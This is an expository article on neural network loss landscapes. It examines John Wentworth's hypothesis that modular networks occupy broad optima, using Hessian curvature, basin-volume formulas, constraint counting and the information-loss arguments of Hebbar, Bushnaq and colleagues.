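# Modular structure and broad optima in neural network loss landscapes

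## Loss landscapes, flat directions and modules

In October 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* that a neural network whose parts exchange few quantities with one another should sit at a "broad" optimum, where many different changes to its parameters barely affect its performance. Training should then tend to produce such networks, because it reaches broad optima more easily. In July 2022, Wentworth restated this hypothesis as the guiding idea for a research project then under way.

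Training produces a network's internal workings, and they are usually hard to interpret. If training favours broad optima, and broad optima are modular, then trained systems should have parts that a researcher can study one at a time. People could then predict something about a network's internal structure before examining it. Wentworth wanted to know, more specifically, whether a system shaped by evolution or training keeps its goals, its model of the world and its search procedure in separate modules. Wentworth guessed that large evolved agents in complex environments do, and tried to prove it.

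*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) uses the term "selection theorem" for a result about what kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution, machine learning or competition for profit, will tend to produce across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem need not mention selection. It could state a property of broad optima and leave the claim that selection finds them to a separate argument. The modularity hypothesis would be a theorem of this sort if someone could prove it.

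### Parameters, loss and optima

A network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. The loss measures the network's error on its data, and training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower it.

A toy network with two parameters, a and b, illustrates most of the important ideas. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it outputs abx. If the task is to return x unchanged and the squares of the inputs average one, the mean squared error is (ab − 1)². The network's parameter space is a plane with axes a and b, and each point in the plane is one setting of the parameters. Plotting the loss as a height above each point gives the loss landscape. The parameter space of a network with a billion parameters has a billion axes and can't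 be drawn, but the same definitions apply.

An optimum is a point where no small change to the parameters improves performance. The toy network has one at a = b = 1, where the loss is zero. "Broad basin" and "broad peak" both mean a broad optimum, because machine-learning researchers plot error, which is lowest at an optimum, while biologists plot fitness, which is highest there.

The breadth of an optimum is how much of the surrounding parameter space performs almost as well. Wentworth explains that a broad optimum in evolution is one where most small mutations reduce fitness only slightly. Wentworth distinguishes breadth from robustness, which concerns changes in the environment. A network at a broad optimum performs almost as well after most small changes to its parameters, but it may still fail on unfamiliar data.

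### Breadth as curvature

With a single parameter, the breadth of an optimum depends on the curvature of the loss. Most smooth curves look like a parabola near their minimum, so at a distance d from the optimum the loss has risen by about ½hd², where h is the second derivative. If we accept up to ε of extra loss, the parameter can move about √(2ε/h) in either direction. For ε = 0.02, this distance is 0.2 when h = 1 and 0.1 when h = 4, so quadrupling the curvature halves the distance.

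With more parameters, the curvature depends on the direction in which they change. If the toy network starts at a = b = 1, raising both numbers by 0.01 makes their product 1.0201 and increases the loss to about 0.0004. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01 instead makes the product 0.9999 and the loss 0.00000001, which is about 40,000 times smaller.

The Hessian is the square matrix that collects this information. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. The diagonal entries give the curvature along each parameter's axis, and the off-diagonal entries give how much a change in one parameter alters the slope along another. In the toy network at a = b = 1, all four entries equal 2.

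Any Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the interactions vanish and a single number gives the curvature. That number is the eigenvalue. The toy network's Hessian has an eigenvalue of 4 in the direction "raise both" and an eigenvalue of 0 in the direction "raise one, lower the other". An eigenvalue of zero means zero curvature, and here it marks a free direction, a way of changing the parameters that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. (The free path actually bends, since the product has to stay at exactly 1, as it does at a = 2, b = ½. The Hessian records only the direction in which the path sets out.)

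Real networks have free directions of the same kind. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give the example of attention heads in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Two of the matrices in each head affect the output only through their product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same output. This is called degeneracy, which means that many parameter settings give the same function, or at least the same loss.

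### From curvature to volume

To compare whole basins one needs a single number for breadth, and the natural choice is the volume of the region around the optimum where the extra loss stays below ε. Vivek Hebbar's primer *Hessian and Basin volume* derives it under the simplest assumption, that the loss is a paraboloid. The region is then an ellipsoid. Along each eigenvector it extends a distance √(2ε/λ) from the centre, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. Multiplying these distances together for all N parameters gives

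V(ε) = C · (2ε)^(N/2) / √(det H)

where C is the volume of a ball of radius one in N dimensions, H is the Hessian, and det H is its determinant, which equals the product of the eigenvalues. For a fixed number of parameters, then, the volume is proportional to ε^(N/2) divided by the square root of the determinant. A large determinant means a narrow optimum.

For two parameters with curvatures 1 and 4, the determinant is 4, its square root is 2, and C is π, so the area is π · 2ε / 2 = πε. When ε = 0.02, the region is an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.2 and 0.1 and an area of about 0.063. If both curvatures were 1, it would be a circle with twice that area.

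If the second curvature is zero, the determinant is also zero, and the formula divides by zero. The region is then a strip of fixed width and unlimited length, so its area is infinite. Discarding the flat direction and measuring only what remains would miss this. In practice, the determinant is usually zero in deep networks.

Hebbar's primer fixes the formula by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue. Part of the constant comes from weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, which curves the loss slightly in every direction. The rest reflects the spread of the random values from which training starts, since training never reaches parameters far outside that spread. Adding 0.01 to each eigenvalue in the example gives an area of about 20πε for curvatures of 1 and 0, against roughly πε for curvatures of 1 and 4. Adding 0.0001 instead raises the first area to about 200πε.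 The size of the advantage is therefore partly a matter of convention, but the case with the flat direction has the larger area whatever the constant. With a constant of 0.01, flattening one direction from a curvature of 1 to 0 multiplies the volume by about ten, and flattening a thousand such directions multiplies it by more than 10^1000. In a large network, the number of free directions can easily affect the volume far more than moderate differences in how steep the other directions are.

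This is also why the choice of flatness measure matters. Hebbar objects that most measures in effect track the sum of the eigenvalues, which is easy to estimate, whereas volume depends on their product. Eigenvalues of 1 and 4 have the same sum as eigenvalues of 4.99 and 0.01, but the second pair gives a basin with about nine times the area.

Adding a constant does not fix a deeper problem, which is that a direction can have zero curvature without being free, even though all free directions have zero curvature. For example, a loss that rises as the fourth power of a parameter has a second derivative of zero at its minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues also mention optima where the points of lowest loss form a cross. The loss x²y², for instance, is zero along both axes, and its Hessian at the origin is zero in every direction, but a diagonal step raises the loss. Such cases require measuring how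 the volume itself changes with ε. The local learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures this. Most of the arguments about modularity still use the Hessian, which is reliable only where the basin is close to a paraboloid.

### Modules and interfaces

A module is a part of a network that does a lot of computation internally but exchanges few quantities, its interface, with the rest of the network. The network in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) is a good example. It has two groups of 100 neurons, each of which receives its own handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if their parities differ. The only information each group needs from the other is therefore whether the other's digit is odd or even.

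Within each group every neuron connects to every other, which makes 10,000 internal connections. In the sparsest version of the network, a single connection runs from each group to the other, so two numbers cross between the groups at each step of the calculation. At the end, the network also compares the two groups' answers and takes the more confident one. Wentworth's first argument for the link between modularity and breadth starts from the mismatch between the thousands of parameters inside each group and the two numbers exchanged at each step.

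### Three senses of modularity

People who discuss modular networks mean at least three different things, and the debate over Wentworth's hypothesis often slides between them.

In one sense, a network is modular if its connections are clustered, so that its neurons fall into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure is a score from network science called Q, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if links were placed at random. For two equal groups, Q ranges from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when no links run between the groups.

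Modularity can also mean that each part has its own function. Béna and Goodman built their network to test whether clustered connections produce this kind of specialisation. They trained versions with between one cross-connection in each direction and all 10,000, and used three measures of whether each group had specialised in its own digit. They retrained a small output layer to see which digit it could identify from each group's activity, searched for the 5% of weights that best identify a digit and noted which group held them, and checked how similar a group's activity stayed when only the other digit changed. At Q = 0.35, which in this network means that about 18% of the possible cross-connections exist, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections remained. So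 connections can be clustered with little functional specialisation, but one small network on one artificial task isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

Parts of a network can also specialise without anyone dividing it into groups beforehand. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute five arithmetic rules at once, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They silenced each weight in turn and recorded how much each rule's output changed. Keeping only the weights that mattered most for one rule preserved much of the network's accuracy on that rule and reduced it on the others. The specialisation was strongest in the deeper layers. Weights in the earlier layers tended to contribute to several rules, so the subnetworks overlap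 and have no clean boundary at which to measure what passes between them.

That count gives the remaining sense of modularity, in which modules exchange few quantities. It differs from clustered connections because the number of connections can differ from the number of quantities they carry. A hundred connections that all carry copies of one value transmit one number, and two connections whose effects always cancel transmit nothing. It also differs from separate functions because specialised modules may still depend heavily on each other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) gives an example in image classifiers whose neuron groups compete for inputs. When training sent each input to only a few groups, the groups specialised and could work alone. When every group took part in every input, they still specialised, but each came to depend on the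 others.

In Wentworth's hypothesis, a system is modular when its subsystems have "low-dimensional interfaces" with one another, meaning that they exchange few numbers. This definition doesn't depend on the wiring that carries the numbers or on whether a person could say what each subsystem is for.

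## The argument from small interfaces

Wentworth's first argument considers a system with a very large number of parameters, which evolution or training adjusts. Many of these parameters influence only one subsystem, as many genes influence only one part of an organism. Wentworth reasons that if a subsystem has more parameters than its interface has dimensions, many changes to those parameters should affect only the subsystem's internal workings. The rest of the system still receives the same numbers, so performance stays the same. An optimum is broad when many such changes around it are harmless.

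If a module with 100 parameters passes two numbers to the rest of a network, keeping those numbers fixed seems to constrain only two of the 100 dimensions in which the parameters can move. That leaves 98 free directions. If the module passed 50 numbers instead, it would have only 50 free directions. On this reasoning, smaller interfaces make broader optima. Wentworth called the reasoning "hand-wavy" and hoped someone could turn it into a theorem.

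### Containing the damage

The same post contains another argument, that modularity limits damage. If most parameters affect only one module, most mutations will harm only that module and the others will keep working. The system then loses little, as long as it can cope without the damaged module. If every parameter affects every module, a mutation can harm the whole system. Wentworth called this argument "more questionable", but gave a calculation with the determinant of the Hessian as one way it turns out to be right.

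The proviso about coping is strong. A system that adds up the outputs of ten equal modules can lose one and keep nine tenths of the total. A system that passes its input through ten modules in a row is just as modular, but the failure of any one ruins the result. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit network, a group whose partner failed could still identify its own digit but could not determine whether that was the digit to report.

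Even where the proviso holds, confining an error to one part of a network does not necessarily make it smaller. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) calculated the effect of fixed-size noise on the neurons in a network's hidden layer, which lies between its input and its output. The expected extra error is proportional to the sum of the squared outgoing weights, and mixing several signals across the same neurons need not change that sum. If a neuron in a modular network feeds one output with a weight of 1, a disturbance of 0.1 moves that output by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the squared error. If the neuron instead feeds four outputs with a weight of ½ each, as it might in a mixed network, the same disturbance moves each output by 0.05 and again adds 0.01 in total.

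Their experiments agree with the calculation. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The network formed four separate groups of neurons when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, but not when the noise had a fixed size or was absent. Networks that they divided into modules from the start withstood noise better than ordinary ones. So containment can help, but how much depends on the kind of disturbance. These experiments test Wentworth's argument only indirectly, because it concerns changes to parameters, not noise in neurons.

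The biological evidence is also less helpful than it looks. One of Wentworth's examples of modularity in organisms is that altering specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, suggested that body plans may be modular for nearly the opposite reason to Wentworth's, because modularity seems to let a small mutation make a big change that isn't automatically bad, such as adding a body segment. That can help a species adapt quickly to a new environment, but it doesn't make the species' current fitness peak broad. Both explanations could be true of the same animal, since a few genes can act as switches while most have small effects.

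Altenberg (2005), in an essay on how genes map onto traits, argued that the evolutionary advantages credited to modularity depend on whether the variations open to an organism line up with the directions in which selection favours change, and "do not derive from modularity per se". Modularity may make that alignment easier to achieve, but it isn't enough on its own.

### The 2022 restatement

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, a post of advice on choosing research projects, Wentworth (2022) returned only to the argument about interfaces. One of the post's recommendations is to start with an intuitive story, which Wentworth illustrated with the modularity project. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq had begun that project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, with Wentworth as mentor, and they describe it in the post series *Selection Theorems: Modularity*.

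The argument from small interfaces is the 2021 argument applied to two modules, each of which can change internally in many ways without changing its external behaviour.

Wentworth added that the story was "way too abstract" to look for straight away in a trained network. Researchers would first have to define a module precisely enough to find one, and define a change within a module. The second definition is difficult if the parameters don't correspond clearly to the functions, as in the early layers of Shi and colleagues' arithmetic network. Wentworth still thought the story was useful because it gives the research a direction, even if it turns out to be wrong.

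### Counting the constraints

The estimate of 98 free directions is too high because an interface number takes a different value on each input. In the two-digit network, for example, what one group sends to the other depends on the image it receives. A change to a module leaves the rest of the network unaffected only if it preserves every interface number on every input. If the interface has k numbers and the module can tell n inputs apart, the change must preserve kn values.

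To preserve the interface, a change to the module's parameters must keep each of the k interface numbers fixed on each of the n inputs, which gives kn equations. For small changes these equations are linear, and each removes at most one dimension from the space of allowed changes. A module with N parameters is therefore guaranteed only N − kn directions that preserve the interface, not N − k. With 100 parameters, 30 inputs and an interface of two numbers, that is 100 − 60 = 40 directions. With 50 inputs, none are guaranteed.

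Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved the corresponding result for whole networks with N parameters, one output and smooth nonlinear steps, trained on n examples, where N is larger than n. Each example gives one equation by requiring the output to equal the correct answer. Cooper showed that the parameter settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth surface with N − n dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Where the equations are independent, the Hessian on this surface has n positive eigenvalues and N − n eigenvalues of zero.

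If the network has b outputs, each example gives b equations, so the surface has N − bn dimensions. Cooper's later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), states the theorem in this form. A module that passes on k numbers is like a network with k outputs, so preserving its interface imposes up to kn constraints.

If a network fits its data exactly and the loss is the squared error, the loss has zero curvature in any direction that leaves every output unchanged to first order. A small step in such a direction introduces errors at most proportional to the square of the step size. The loss squares these errors, so it grows no faster than the fourth power of the step size. It may still increase, so the direction is not necessarily free.

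### The objection from undivided networks

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic problem in a comment on the 2022 post. An undivided network can be treated as a single large module. It too can change internally in many ways without changing its visible behaviour, so it isn't clear why dividing it should help. Wentworth replied, "I'm also not entirely convinced by this argument, for the same reason."

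Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, defended the argument by saying that a modular system has several modules by definition, so Wentworth's criterion doesn't apply to a network with only one. This is a fair point about the word "modular", but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because checking whether modular networks have broader optima than others requires counting the free directions of both.

Lucius Bushnaq, from the modularity project, pointed out that the argument still needs to show that two modules with half the parameters each have more freedom than one module with all of them. Intuition suggests the reverse, because a network with two modules has two places where particular behaviour has to stay the same, and an undivided network has only one. When another commenter asked whether more constraints would mean less breadth, Bushnaq agreed that, at first sight, the argument seems to support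 the opposite of its intended conclusion. Bushnaq still thought that modularity and breadth go together, but for a different reason, related to how much information about the input a network discards.

### Two modules against one network

To make the objection exact, suppose a network has 30 training inputs, one output and two modules of 100 parameters each. The front module computes two numbers and passes them to the back module, which produces the output.

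In Wentworth's story, a harmless change preserves both the interface and the output. The front module must preserve 2 × 30 = 60 interface values, which leaves at least 40 free directions. The back module's inputs are unchanged and it must preserve 30 output values, which leaves at least 70. Together the modules have at least 110 directions of zero curvature.

But performance depends only on the output, so the interface can change as long as the back module compensates. Preserving the 30 output values places at most 30 constraints on all 200 parameters, which leaves at least 170 free directions. The same bound applies to an undivided network with 200 parameters, because it also has 30 output values to preserve.

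| Network | What stays fixed | Constraints (at most) | Directions of zero curvature (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules | Interface and output | 90 | 110 |
| Two modules | Output only | 30 | 170 |
| Undivided | Output | 30 | 170 |

So Byrnes was right that Wentworth's argument, as stated, gives modular networks no advantage. It doesn't put them at a disadvantage either, because the extra constraints disappear once the interface can change.

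If all the constraints are independent, 60 of the modular network's 170 directions change the interface, and Wentworth's story leaves these out. The toy network that outputs abx has only this kind of freedom. If a is the front module and b is the back module, the interface is ax. Keeping ax the same on every input fixes a, and keeping abx the same as well fixes b, so neither parameter can move. The network's only free direction raises a, which changes the interface, and lowers b to compensate.

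Compensating changes can also make a network less modular. In the four-function task that Qian and colleagues set, a modular solution keeps the four inputs separate throughout the network. They point out that in many more solutions, the early layers mix the inputs arbitrarily and the later layers unmix them. They call the modular solutions "vanishing subspaces" of the space of possible solutions.

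This raises a difficulty for Wentworth but doesn't refute him, because the number of solutions of one type doesn't measure how broad any single solution is. In a purely linear network, which only multiplies and adds, gradually mixing the hidden signals while adjusting the next layer to unmix them leaves the output unchanged. The modular solution and the mixed ones therefore lie in the same flat valley. A preference for broad regions might bring training to that valley, but it wouldn't explain why training would stop at the modular part.

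### Redundant constraints

Two networks with the same bound can still differ in breadth, because the bound treats all the constraints as independent. In the toy network, ten nonzero training inputs give ten equations, but each reduces to ab = 1, so there is only one constraint. A modular network would have more flat directions than an undivided one if more of its constraints were redundant. In the example with 200 parameters, the modular network would have 180 directions of zero curvature if only 20 of its 30 constraints were independent.

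Redundancy matters far more than the raw count in any realistic case. With 200 training inputs, the count does not guarantee that the 200-parameter network has any flat directions, whether or not it is modular. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) found that bounds that multiply the number of examples by the number of outputs are too coarse to be of much use. In one of their tests, such a bound exceeded the number of parameters.

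Constraints can be redundant even when there are infinitely many. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer that has to reproduce the behaviour of a smaller network on infinitely many inputs. The paper defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions a randomly placed plane in parameter space must have to be certain to contain a perfect solution. If the set of solutions is flat, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of independent constraints.

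Suppose the network has D inputs and M hidden neurons, and the smaller target network has R hidden neurons. Araya and colleagues proved that the intrinsic dimension is at most R(D + 1) + M and, when D is 5 or more, at least R(D − 2) + M. With 10 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and a target of three neurons, the network has 600 parameters and an intrinsic dimension between 74 and 83. Doubling the target to six neurons raises the range to 98–116. The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on how complicated the task is, and collecting more examples doesn't increase it further.

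The proof of the upper limit shows where much of the freedom comes from. Three of the 50 neurons can copy the target while the other 47 have outgoing weights of zero. The 11 incoming parameters of each spare neuron can then take any values without affecting the output, which gives 517 free directions. An undivided network much larger than its task requires therefore already has hundreds of free directions, and a modular network would have to have even more.

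A small interface can produce a broader optimum, at least in a linear network. For example, a network with 20 inputs, 22 hidden neurons and 20 outputs has 880 weights. Suppose it has to compute a function that depends on only two combinations of the inputs. In a solution with a small interface, the first layer passes on only those two combinations. In a solution with a large interface, the first layer passes on all 20 dimensions of the input and the second layer ignores 18 of them. Both solutions compute the same function with the same number of parameters.

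Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent constraints in linear networks. For this network, when it fits its data exactly and the inputs vary in all 20 dimensions, the number is

20r₁ + 20r₂ − r₁r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the ranks of the two layers' weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent quantities that it passes on. The frugal solution has r₁ = r₂ = 2, which gives 76 constraints and leaves 804 directions of zero curvature. The wasteful solution has r₁ = 20 and r₂ = 2, which gives 400 constraints and leaves 480.

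The difference arises because the second layer's output can depend only on what reaches that layer. When all 20 dimensions reach it, most changes to its weights add something unwanted to the output, so most of its weights have to stay as they are. When only two numbers reach it, far fewer changes can do harm. The ranks are the same whether two of the hidden neurons carry those numbers or all 22 share them, so the advantage comes from how few quantities pass between the layers, which is Wentworth's sense of modularity, and not from clustered wiring.

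The raw count would not have shown this, because 30 training examples and 20 outputs give 600 constraints for both solutions. The smaller numbers are consistent with Cooper's theorem, because the theorem allows for an arbitrarily small change to the data. A linear network with 20 inputs can't fit 30 examples whose answers have each shifted slightly at random, so no exact solutions would remain.

How far the linear example carries over to ordinary networks is less clear. Singh and colleagues tested their formulas on a small nonlinear network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons. They kept only as many directions as the formula specified and reconstructed the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. This is good evidence that most constraints in small nonlinear networks are redundant too, but they did not compare modular solutions with non-modular ones.

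The interface argument is therefore still missing a reason why the constraints on a modular network's output should be more redundant than those on an undivided network that does the same task equally well. Extra parameters inside each module can't be the reason, because the undivided network has just as many.

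## The argument from discarded information

As an alternative to the interface argument, Bushnaq suggested that an optimum is broader the more information about the input the network discards while still getting the right answer. For example, a network that reports whether a handwritten digit is odd or even can discard the slant of the writing, the thickness of the stroke and, eventually, which digit it is. Modules are consistent with this suggestion because they pass on only small summaries of what goes on inside them. If the suggestion is right, it explains why there are redundant constraints, which the interface argument did not.

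Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, had worked out the link between dropped information and breadth two months earlier.

### Behavioural gradients

Hebbar considers a network that has N parameters and one output and fits its n training inputs exactly. The behavioural gradient for input i, written gᵢ, is the vector of the output's derivatives with respect to the N parameters, evaluated at that input. A small step v in parameter space changes the output on input i by about the dot product gᵢ · v, so a step perpendicular to gᵢ leaves that output unchanged to first order.

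The matrix G collects these gradients, with one column for each input and one row for each parameter. Its rank is the number of independent directions among its columns. Now suppose the network sits on a smooth surface of perfect solutions. Moving along the surface changes none of the training outputs, so every direction along it is perpendicular to every gradient. The gradients span rank(G) dimensions, and only N − rank(G) dimensions of parameter space are perpendicular to all of them. So

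dimension of the solution surface ≤ N − rank(G)

In the toy network that outputs abx, the derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax. At a = b = 1, the gradient is (1, 1) for the input 1 and (2, 2) for the input 2. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so G has rank 1 however many inputs there are. The solution surface can therefore have at most one dimension, and the actual surface, the curve ab = 1, has one.

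If all n gradients are independent, the limit is N − n, the number in Cooper's theorem. The surface can have more dimensions only if some gradients are linear combinations of others. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, put this more plainly in a comment on Hebbar's post. In his version, if one optimum has five more flat directions than another, five of the training examples "didn't matter" at the flatter one, because the rest already imposed the same constraints.

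The matrix G also gives the curvature. At a perfect fit, a small step v creates an error of about gᵢ · v on input i, so the sum of squared errors becomes about Σ(gᵢ · v)². This sum is zero only if v is perpendicular to every gradient. The Hessian is 2GGᵀ, where Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. It has the same rank as G, so for squared error exactly N − rank(G) independent directions have zero curvature.

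The solution surface can have fewer dimensions than the formula allows, because the loss can still rise along a direction of zero curvature. If a network outputs (a² + b²)x and the correct output is always zero, the only solution is a = b = 0. G has rank 0 there, so the formula allows a two-dimensional surface, even though the solution is a single point.

### When inputs merge

Two inputs merge at a layer if the layer's neurons output the same numbers, called activations, for both. Every later computation is then the same for both inputs, so the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters can differ only in the entries for earlier parameters.

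Suppose 12 inputs merge at a layer with 5 parameters before it and 1,000 after it. Each gradient has 1,005 entries, but the last 1,000 are the same for all 12 inputs. Every gradient is then a linear combination of 6 vectors, one for each early parameter and one for the shared entries. The matrix of gradients therefore has rank at most 6, so the 12 inputs impose at most 6 independent constraints.

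Hebbar states that some dependence among the gradients is certain whenever there are fewer early parameters than merged inputs. The shared entries make the actual condition slightly stricter. With 11 early parameters, 12 gradients could still be independent, so dependence is guaranteed only with 10 or fewer.

Merging therefore helps most when it happens early. If 100 parameters came before the layer, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 101 independent gradients, which does not restrict 12 inputs.

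Hebbar adds that the effect is stronger when ReLU neurons do the merging. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Slightly changing its incoming weights then has no effect, because the total stays negative, so the early entries of the gradient are often zero as well. Take a network with four parameters that outputs

v · max(0, wx + c) + d

with v = w = 1 and c = d = 0. For the inputs −3, −2 and −1 the neuron is off, and the gradient with respect to (w, c, v, d) is (0, 0, 0, 1) every time. These inputs impose one constraint between them. For 1, 2 and 3 the gradients are (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 3, 1), which span two dimensions. The six inputs together give a rank of 3, which leaves one flat direction (raising w and lowering v).

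So discarding information can produce flat directions. Spencer Becker-Kahn, who worked in the same research training programme as Hebbar, doubted that the reverse holds. Hebbar replied by asking for a plausible cause of low rank that doesn't involve losing information.

Low rank can come from the simplicity of the function a network computes, as well as from discarded information. The toy network never merges two inputs, because abx is different for every x, yet all its gradients are parallel. Similarly, if the neuron in the four-parameter network were linear, the network would keep the same six inputs apart, but the rank on them would be 2 instead of 3, because it would compute a simpler function whose gradients overlap more.

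Some readers disliked the name for a related reason. One commenter on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* argued that examples that add no constraint are redundant data, which isn't the same as a network losing information. Another agreed that the phrase seemed "kinda sketchy".

### Hebbar's small networks

Hebbar also found, in a case study of a very small network, that information loss was a good qualitative description of why the gradients became dependent. But in experiments on networks with about 20 parameters, trained on four examples, the dimension of the solution surface was a poor predictor of which solution training would reach.

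Further experiments made this more puzzling. Training was less likely to find a solution with dependent gradients when the network had more spare parameters. Hebbar guessed that spare parameters make solutions that are less flat more plentiful, but admitted to being "quite confused".

Oliver Sourbut suggested in a comment that the largest solution surfaces might be so few that they add little to the total volume. Hebbar thought this was roughly correct and connected it to the ways neurons can swap places. For example, ten different functions can be assigned to ten hidden neurons in 3,628,800 ways. If five neurons are idle and the others compute five different functions, there are only 30,240 ways. The idle neurons make each solution flatter but reduce the number of arrangements by a factor of 120.

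Results from such tiny networks can't establish what happens in large ones, but they are evidence against the simple rule that training leads to the solutions with the greatest number of flat directions.

Bushnaq had another objection to counting flat directions. The limited spread of the starting values caps the useful length of a flat direction, so the volume can depend heavily on whether another direction is extremely or only moderately steep. A better theory would have to include how steep the directions are as well as how many are flat.

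### Counting features

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, gave a formula that covers both. They write the loss L as a sum over training inputs of ℓ(f), where f is the network's output on an input and ℓ is the loss for that output. Differentiating twice gives

∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = Σₓ [ ℓ″ · (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ) + ℓ′ · ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ ]

where θⱼ and θₖ are two of the parameters. At perfect loss, no change to any output can improve it, so ℓ′ is zero on every input and the second term vanishes. If ℓ″ is the same everywhere, as it is for squared error, the Hessian is

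Hⱼₖ = ℓ″ · Σₓ (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ)

Each derivative ∂f/∂θⱼ is a function of the input, which McDougall and colleagues call a feature. The sum is taken over the inputs, and each term is the product of two features, so the sum is their inner product. The inner product of a feature with itself is the square of its size, and two features are orthogonal if their inner product is zero.

This is the matrix GGᵀ again. Hebbar works with the columns of G, which belong to inputs, while McDougall and colleagues work with the rows, which belong to parameters. Any matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns, so the number of independent features equals the number of independent constraints.

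For example, suppose a network outputs f = a + bx + c(2x) and the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. Its features are 1, x and 2x, with the values (1, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2) on these inputs. Setting ℓ″ = 1 for simplicity, their inner products give this Hessian:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **c** | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Its eigenvalues are 3, 10 and 0. The constant feature is orthogonal to the others and gives the eigenvalue of 3. The features x and 2x differ only in scale, so the network has three parameters but only two independent features. Together, x and 2x give one steep direction, with a curvature of 10, and one flat direction. Along the flat direction, b rises by 2 for every 1 that c falls, and the resulting changes to the output, 2x and −2x, cancel.

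If the last term were cx² instead, the third feature would have the values (1, 0, 1). The eigenvalues would be about 4.56, 2 and 0.44, so no direction would be flat. Replacing a redundant feature with an independent one removes a flat direction.

The size of the features is harder to interpret than their number. The toy network computes the same function at a = b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, and it has one independent feature at both points, but its nonzero eigenvalue is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. The features are larger at the second point only because the weights are less balanced.

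McDougall and colleagues connect their formula to discarded information through the number of features. Features that depend on independent parts of the input are independent of each other, while those that depend on the same parts are more likely to be combinations of one another. If a network ignores most of its input, its features have fewer parts to depend on, so it should have more flat directions. This argument fits less well with modules that each handle a separate part of the input.

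They also hoped that independent features would give them a better definition of a module. Because connections can carry copies of one signal or cancel out, they proposed describing each layer by orthogonal features instead of neurons. They would multiply the activations of every pair of neurons, add up the products over the training data, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as the features. Two neurons that always had the same activation would count as one feature. They planned to test whether these features were easier to understand than neurons.

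The formula covers only small changes near a perfect fit. Away from a perfect fit, the term with ℓ′ remains, and McDougall and colleagues were unsure how the formula would work there. Bushnaq later worked on a version that uses learning coefficients instead of the Hessian.

### From discarded information to modules

Modules do not appear in these formulas. Bushnaq linked modularity to breadth in the July 2022 reply to Byrnes, offering a guiding intuition that modularity seems connected to abstraction, abstraction to generality, and generality to breadth. Abstraction here means keeping the information that matters for a task and dropping the rest. A general solution is one that doesn't depend on fine-tuning to particular cases. The table shows which parts of the argument follow from the mathematics.

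| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Merging enough inputs early makes their gradients dependent | Derived |
| Dependent gradients give directions of zero curvature | Derived for a perfect fit with squared error |
| Modular networks work with abstractions | Intuition |
| Abstraction leads to generality | Intuition |
| General solutions are broad | Intuition, with partial support from the formulas |

The modularity project linked modularity with abstraction for its own reasons. It held that an optimiser with perfect information about its task tends to produce a finely tuned, tangled solution, and that a modular solution copes better with unforeseen natural changes. That is plausible, but a module with a small interface doesn't have to discard information. It can pass on a single number that takes a different value on each of a million inputs, which keeps them all distinct. Wentworth's definition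 of a module only limits how many numbers cross the interface, so it doesn't ensure that inputs merge, as Hebbar's guarantee requires.

The link between generality and breadth is also incomplete, because G includes only the training inputs. Two networks on the same solution surface agree on those inputs but may behave completely differently on others, even on inputs very similar to them. A large solution surface therefore doesn't show that any particular network on it will handle new data well.

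Where a network discards information also affects how many directions have zero curvature. In the earlier network with 30 training inputs and two modules of 100 parameters each, suppose the front module's summary has only two possible values, such as "odd" and "even". The features that belong to the back module's parameters depend only on this summary, so at most two of them are independent. At least 98 of the back module's 100 directions therefore have zero curvature, compared with the 70 guaranteed by counting training inputs.

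However, the guaranteed number of flat directions for the whole network stays at 170, the same as for an undivided network. The gradients can still differ in the front module's 100 entries, which is enough to make all 30 independent.

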